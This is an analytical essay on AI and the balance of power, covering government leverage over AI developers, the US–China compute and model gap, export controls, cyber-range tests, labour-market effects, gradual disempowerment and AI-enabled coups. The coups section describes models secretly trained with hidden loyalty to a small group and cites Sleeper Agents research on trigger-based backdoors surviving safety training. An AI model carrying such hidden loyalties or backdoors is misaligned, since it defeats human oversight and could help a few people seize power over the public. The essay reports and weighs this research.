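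AI companies may have less freedom to release models than they seem to. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. His article does not name the models or its sources. If it is accurate, the government has more power than the public record shows, because the public does not see disputes over models that officials stop before release.

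### The dispute over military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the talks failed. At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day.

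On 5 March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to drop Anthropic altogether. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in work for the Pentagon. It refused to change its position on surveillance and weapons, and sued.

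In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one of the Pentagon's two legal designations was unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the restrictions on using Claude for Pentagon work remain in place for now. Anthropic said it might seek further review.

The Pentagon won the right to buy AI without the supplier's conditions. Anthropic kept its conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, which seems to have cost it surprisingly little. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, just after the ban, was $11.6 billion, 58 times the value of the whole contract.

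The time it took to replace Claude is a better measure of dependence. By mid-June, about three and a half months after the break, the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models and said it would no longer rely on a single provider. It could therefore get a similar service elsewhere, but not immediately. Up to a third of the work was still on Claude, even though the president had told everyone to stop using it at once. The Pentagon's position would be weaker if only one company had a good enough model, or if every company that had one insisted on the same conditions.

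### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

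The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the government's AI task force agreed on some with the companies. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Deadlines in January cover standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Missing a deadline carries no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

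The White House wanted visible oversight without a new law, and the companies presumably wanted to avoid one. Both got what they wanted. The government set a timetable, but each company hires its own auditor, which has a reason not to be too harsh because it depends on the company for its fees. Financial audits have the same problem, which is why governments back them with legal penalties.

The accord could still become stronger. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and companies that have already hired auditors would find it hard to argue that audits are impossible. Officials have also begun to use the accord as a standard. During the cryptography episode, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, reminded the companies that they had committed to act responsibly. For now, the accord is evidence that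 the government can get the companies to negotiate, but not that it can use voluntary promises to make them act against their interests.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing, a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

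New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, down from the $10 million the legislature voted for, because the governor negotiated a reduction after the industry lobbied against the bill. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine is unlikely to worry a large developer unless it comes with a scandal.

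The Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first to require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's governor had vetoed a bill that included this requirement two years earlier.

The companies' victory of 2024 was therefore partly temporary. They have limited most of the rules to disclosure, but they could not prevent all state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could still override them.

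### Who depends on whom

Governments arguably keep the decisive power because they can forbid a sale, cancel a contract, refuse a permit for a power station, fine a company or jail its managers, and no developer can do any of this to a government. In June Anthropic lost its two newest products within hours. It responded with a public statement and sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue its case. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

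These government powers have limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. Switching off a widely used model also hurts the companies that use it to find flaws in their own software, and doing so causes more harm as more of the economy depends on AI.

The counterargument is that officials can't use their powers well without knowing what the models can do, and the companies know this best. The government ran the Manhattan Project itself, whereas today it learns much of what it knows about AI from companies with their own interests. It heard about the weaknesses in encryption from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reportedly about the flaw in Fable from Amazon. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models properly.

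Expertise gives a company influence over what officials worry about and how they word their rules, but much less power to refuse what officials ask for. Air forces have depended for decades on a few aircraft makers. Those companies lobby hard and win expensive contracts, but they don't decide where the aircraft fly. Anthropic sought something closer to that kind of control when it set limits on the use of its models for surveillance and weapons, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

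## AI and the balance between states since 2022

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test. Europe has a small share of both chips and models. No government is publicly known to have forced a concession from another by using or threatening to use AI.

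### Chips and computing capacity

Analysts count AI compute in H100 equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since then and reached 17.1 million H100 equivalents, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. Epoch AI had put the American share at about three quarters and China's at 15 percent for May 2025. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent.

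On these figures the ratio of American to Chinese compute rose from 5 to 7.2 in 17 months:

T = (17 months × 0.693) / ln(7.2 / 5) ≈ 32 months

This doubling time is very uncertain because the two estimates behind it count different things. The 2025 estimate came from a list of large computer clusters that covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, while the 2026 estimate adds up chips delivered since 2022. If China's real share in May 2025 was 11 percent, the doubling time would be about 18 years. If it was 10 percent, China's share has risen slightly since then.

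Data on ownership by company are more consistent over time. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's was growing at a rate that would double it about every 40 months. Their share is an imperfect measure of the American share, because some of their data centres are abroad and other American companies own part of the remaining compute.

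The United States designs most of these chips but makes few of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost every leading AI chip, so the American lead depends on factories on an island that China claims. A disruption would also hurt China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States.

China's main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Huawei's chip output relative to Nvidia's is doubling about every 23 months. But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. Epoch AI expects that share to fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory.

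### Models, money and researchers

The United States released 40 notable AI models in 2024, China 15 and Europe 3, according to Scientific American. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, or 23 times China's. This comparison excludes state money, which matters more in China. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

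The trend in talent is less favourable to the United States. The number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with a steep drop in the last year, according to The Next Web (2026). This figure counts only new arrivals, so the country could still have the most researchers for years, and the effect on its models would probably be delayed.

Europe is trying to catch up in computing capacity. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*). Four American companies planned to invest roughly $650 billion in 2026 alone. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*,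 November 2026).

To raise its share of the world's compute from 5 to 15 percent in four years, Europe would have to double its compute relative to the rest of the world's about every 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that pace until 2030, Europe's capacity would have to grow more than a hundredfold to reach 15 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a European share of around 5 percent in 2031, which seems much more likely at present spending levels.

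### How many months behind is China?

Most of China's best-known models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The leading American models are mostly closed, and customers reach them only through the developer. Researchers often estimate the gap between the two by looking back in time:

Lag = date an open model's weights appear − first date a closed model scored as high

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score matched one that an Anthropic model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

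The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a much longer lag earlier in the year. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine sets of problems. It treated models like students sitting an exam and used the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where p is a model's chance of solving a problem, θ is the model's ability and δ is the problem's difficulty. Fitting the formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek itself chose to report, the lag was only about two months.

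The choice of tests explains much of this difference. On one public mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and the best American model 100. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and a test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show which is better. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI is part of the American government, one of the competitors, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

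| Source | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against the best American ones | Average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 against American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models against closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models against closed ones, hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro against closed models | December 2026 | 3 months |

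It is less clear whether the gap is narrowing, because the estimates conflict. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by mid-2026. In Raschka's data, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for its successor. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in 2026.

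Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete. This length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The ratio between them therefore has a doubling time of

T = 1 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 13 months

At that pace, open models would catch up in about eleven months. I would not put much weight on this estimate, since it extends two short trends.

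Percentage estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI are even less reliable. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) puts the gap at 6 percent and cites Bloomberg Intelligence for an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. Such gaps shrink when tests become too easy, even if the weaker model is no closer on hard problems.

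The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025, but claims that China has caught up are overstated. These comparisons cover only models that the public can use or download, so they miss any lead a developer has in unreleased models.

### What export controls have done

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. It later added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Without the most advanced machines, Chinese factories cannot pack circuits as densely as TSMC does, so each chip does less work. A shortage of this memory also limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Huawei's best current chip has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100.

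China still has access to advanced chips despite the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into the country through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal.

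The US government has loosened its export controls too. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed such sales case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same raw processing speed as an H100, so a million of them would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

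There is strong evidence that chip controls have held back China's chip supply. Their effect on its models is much less clear, because those models lag by only months despite a roughly sevenfold disadvantage in compute. Chinese developers have learned to get more out of each chip, and a follower can copy methods that a leader has already shown to work. Chip controls also do little to stop "distilling", which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

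Supporters of the controls can argue that China would have caught up without them. This may be true, but Epoch AI's comparison can't test it because it starts in 2023, after the controls began. Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. But Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace what China has lost.

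The chip controls may limit China's use of AI more than its ability to develop it. A company can train one excellent model with a limited number of chips, but it needs far more to run that model for hundreds of millions of people. If Ding is right that broad use across an economy decides which state rises, a shortage of chips would hurt China more than being a few months behind on benchmark tests.

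### Hacking tests from April to December 2026

AI has advanced especially fast in cybersecurity. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over without human help. Its first range modelled on a company network, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it (The Decoder; AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

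AISI then built harder networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest network in every completed run. This network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

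These results do not show that the models could break into any well-run company, because no defenders were trying to stop them, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The advance in eight months is still striking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

China is further behind in cyber capabilities than in general ability. In July 2026 the two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts; no model from any country was known to have done so before April.

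### Has any state gained leverage?

States use AI to hack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. Spying of this kind can give a state useful information without changing what its rival does.

No state is publicly known to have won a concession because its AI was better at hacking. Part of the reason may be that a successful threat might never become public. But hacking is also hard to use as a threat. A government that proves it can break into a rival's power grid shows the rival which flaws to fix, and one that offers no proof may not be believed. Defenders can use the same models to find those flaws first. The record of nuclear threats also suggests that opponents do not always give way to a frightening capability.

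Control of supplies has brought more leverage than AI itself. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. That November it suspended some of the restrictions, while the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to many more Chinese-owned companies. In June 2026 an American order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models showed that access to AI could become a similar tool, but the US government gave a security reason and asked other countries for nothing in return.

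### The US–China talks

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026).

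US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

The talks suggest that both governments take the risk of an accident or a misunderstanding seriously. The AI channel came less than four years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. But presidents also discuss ordinary trade matters such as soybeans at summits, so the talks are weak evidence of how important either government thinks AI is, and neither side accepted a limit on what it may build.

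The losses governments accept are better evidence of how high they think the stakes are. American export controls have cost Nvidia a great deal of business, so Washington clearly thinks China's access to compute matters. But it also agreed to let Nvidia sell China up to a million H200s. It would hardly have let its main rival buy so many good chips if it were convinced that a lead of a few months would decide the contest.

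### Could a short lead be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He argues that whether a lead of months could bring such an advantage depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins, whereas several projects will advance together if it takes decades.

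A simple formula shows why speed matters so much:

Leader's advantage = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, by Mozilla's estimate, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. On these figures, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. That advantage is useful, but far too small to let one great power dominate another. If the doubling time fell to half a month and the lag stayed the same, the best closed models could handle tasks more than 400 times as long.

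The lag might not stay the same, though, because leads shrink as researchers change employers, spies steal files, and rivals learn a lot just from seeing that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and GPT-5.5 was available within four weeks of Anthropic's announcement. A leader would also need time to turn its software into weapons, factories or a stronger economy, and even the American nuclear monopoly brought few new gains.

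Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that a lead could become decisive, since AI systems that do AI research might fit a decade of progress into a year. But they expect rivals to act before that happens. A state that saw a rival gaining such a lead could hack the rival's training runs or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

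Data centres are large, visible and easy to hit, but a state would struggle to know when to sabotage a rival's. It has to notice the danger while sabotage can still work, and much of the relevant progress now happens in models that companies keep private. Attacking too early could start a war over a lead that would have disappeared anyway. Timing was easier in nuclear deterrence, because a state needed to respond only after an attack had begun. With AI, it would have to strike first on the basis of a guess.

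## AI and the bargaining power of workers and citizens

American employers are hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but unemployment is low and older workers have lost little. Some researchers expect a much bigger change later, well beyond anything in the current data, in which governments and companies no longer need most people's work and so have less reason to listen to them.

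### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, until June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. For example, construction work ranks low and software development ranks high.

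Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

At that pace, the ratio of young workers in exposed jobs to those in other jobs would halve about every 12 years. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample.

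Firms cut back by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

The best reason to suspect that AI has reduced young workers' employment is the pattern across occupations. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over or use the model to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, with no similar fall where they mainly use the model for help. An ordinary slowdown in hiring would not obviously produce this difference.

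### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is a mistake to blame AI for the fall in job advertisements. They found that advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that this began in 2022, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Fabien Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, so he has an interest in the answer, but the timing is a real problem for the AI explanation.

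Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations. The table shows the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
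| All three | −8.0 points (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference, and neither does leaving out computer occupations. But the interest-rate measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on offices.

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. But graduates may also be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

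Over-hiring explains some of the fall. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost only what they had gained, and they have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018–19 level.

A bigger weakness is that large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the ADP sample than of the American economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap for young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but the 19 percent shortfall may well overstate the effect nationally.

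### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. It had 31.9 million, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

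The fall is real, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the first losses in the main office sectors to late 2022, before firms could have done much with ChatGPT.

The report's evidence on entry-level jobs points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the wider economy, the entry-level share hardly changed.

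RAISE US exists to help workers displaced by AI, so it has some reason to see displacement as a large problem. Its partners include Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

### Studies that find little effect

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Unemployment in this group did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

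Unemployment figures would miss much of the decline in new graduates' job prospects, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and ends up working in a shop counts as employed. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial earnings fell by 13 percent for new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Their initial employment fell by 5 percentage points.

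Other results are harder to reconcile. Brookings cites a 2025 study in which unemployment rose less in more exposed occupations, but Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) found that it rose more, especially among the young. Kaymak's data are more recent and, like the payroll study's, show that exposed workers took longer to find new jobs but did not lose jobs faster.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations and found that real wages grew more slowly in those exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. This is nearly the opposite of what the payroll study found. The wage slowdown was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, which is odd if AI mainly does office work, so the result needs confirmation.

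*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects little hiring and little firing for another year. Unemployment was 4.03 percent in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*.

Low unemployment does not guarantee that workers can bargain. An employee's strongest argument for a raise is often another job offer. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that since language models appeared, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for workers highly exposed to AI than for others. This probably weakens their bargaining position even while they keep their jobs and pay.

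Organised workers have had some success. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for almost five months and won a contract that stops studios from forcing them to use AI. But the studios could not yet replace them, and they were a small group with a strong union, whereas most American office workers have no union.

### Labour's share of income and the richest 1 percent

Labour's share of US business output was above 60 percent for most of the twentieth century and has mostly fallen since about 2000. In the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8 percent, the lowest since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. Economists usually attribute the decline to trade, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms. AI can have contributed very little by 2025, when it was still saving workers little time.

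AI has had more influence on wealth. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1 percent of American households held 31.7 percent of household wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 23 percent in 1989. At that rate, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's doubles about every 57 years. Their share was already about 30 percent when ChatGPT appeared, so AI can explain at most a small part of the rise. It probably explains some of it, because the richest 1 percent own about half of all stocks and investors have bid up AI companies. A fall in the stock market would reverse that gain.

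The economist Paul Krugman is more worried about how this inequality will shape AI's effects. His *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026) argues that the America of the 1950s, with its high taxes on the rich and strong competition policy, would probably have contained the harm from AI. Today a few billionaires have the money to influence the rules, though AI may provoke a backlash against them. Nobody can test the claim about the 1950s, but nineteenth-century Britain lends some support to Krugman's point, since employers there made their largest gains while workers could neither vote nor legally organise.

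### Why governments have needed their people

Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. People who can refuse to do these things have some power even where they can't vote. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

If machines could do this work, rulers would lose much less when people refused to do it. This hasn't happened yet. In 2024 about five sixths of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of it from wages. Almost all soldiers and officials are still human. Young programmers are getting fewer job offers, which may reduce their bargaining power with employers, but this has not made the government noticeably less dependent on its citizens.

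Oil states offer a partial test of the theory, because a government that sells oil needs less from its taxpayers, though it still needs soldiers and officials. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries rich in oil tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that rising oil income made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government needs its taxpayers less.

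### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions can't function without human workers and decision-makers.

Suppose a company replaces its analysts with AI because its competitors have done so. A ministry then does the same to save money, and an army does it to keep up with a rival. Each decision makes sense by itself, but together they reduce workers' share of income. Companies then have less reason to cater to workers, who have less to spend, and governments have less reason to please them, because they pay less tax. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which affects what they want from politics. Companies that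 profit from AI lobby for rules that suit them.

People might still vote at the end of this process, but they would have little influence over a system too complicated for them to follow. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become permanent. It could happen without AI systems rebelling, or even disobeying the organisations that use them.

The first step, replacing people because competitors do, is familiar from economic history. The later steps are much less certain. Voters could tax AI profits or ban certain uses while they still had influence, and they would have years to notice the problem if the change really were gradual. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those who hold back lose out to competitors. A country that kept human officials and soldiers, for example, might fall behind one that replaced them. This reply is strongest for armies, where falling behind can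 be fatal, and weaker for tax offices. Kulveit and colleagues also give no timetable, which makes their argument hard to refute.

### AI-enabled coups

A small group might also take power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that a coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI that could fight, plan and administer would make much of this cooperation unnecessary.

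Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to stage a coup with AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer's senior staff could secretly train a model to serve them, and the army and civil service could install it without knowing about this loyalty. The model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan the coup, find weak points in networks and design weapons.

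Experimental evidence supports one part of this. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can learn to write unsafe code when its prompt contains a particular trigger, and that standard safety training may fail to remove this behaviour. Responding to a trigger is far simpler than staying loyal to a person across many situations, but the result shows that a buyer can't assume ordinary training would remove hidden behaviour.

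No army yet relies on AI as much as the other scenarios require. Rival developers have also usually caught up within months, at least with each other's public models, so one group might not have a capability to itself for long.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments build AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best systems. The first proposal is hard to carry out because a president who uses the army illegally will usually claim to be acting within the law. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also showed that a government can object strongly to a supplier's restrictions.

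### Carvalho on elites that no longer need workers

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He assumes that AI matches humans at most mental work and that capable robots follow.

In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up much of the economy and become partners of the security services. They could then punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as a national strike would. As Carvalho notes, this power depends on the leading companies staying well ahead of cheaper competitors. Open-weight models trail the best by a few months, which makes such a lead less likely for now.

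Carvalho's argument about democracy does not depend on such a lead. He points out that industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, and argues that elites who need neither workers nor soldiers would have little reason to keep public education or pay everyone a basic income. He also expects people to learn less once they can't compete with AI, which would make them even easier to replace and might shrink the economy.

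Carvalho describes how things could go wrong but doesn't estimate the probability. He also treats the elite as having a single interest, although factory owners and landowners fought over grain tariffs in the 1840s, and politicians competing for office have often sought support from poorer voters. If AI made a society many times richer, supporting everyone would cost the AI's owners only a small share of their income. But people living on that support would depend on the owners' goodwill, so they might be comfortable and still have little power.

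### Votes, property and new work

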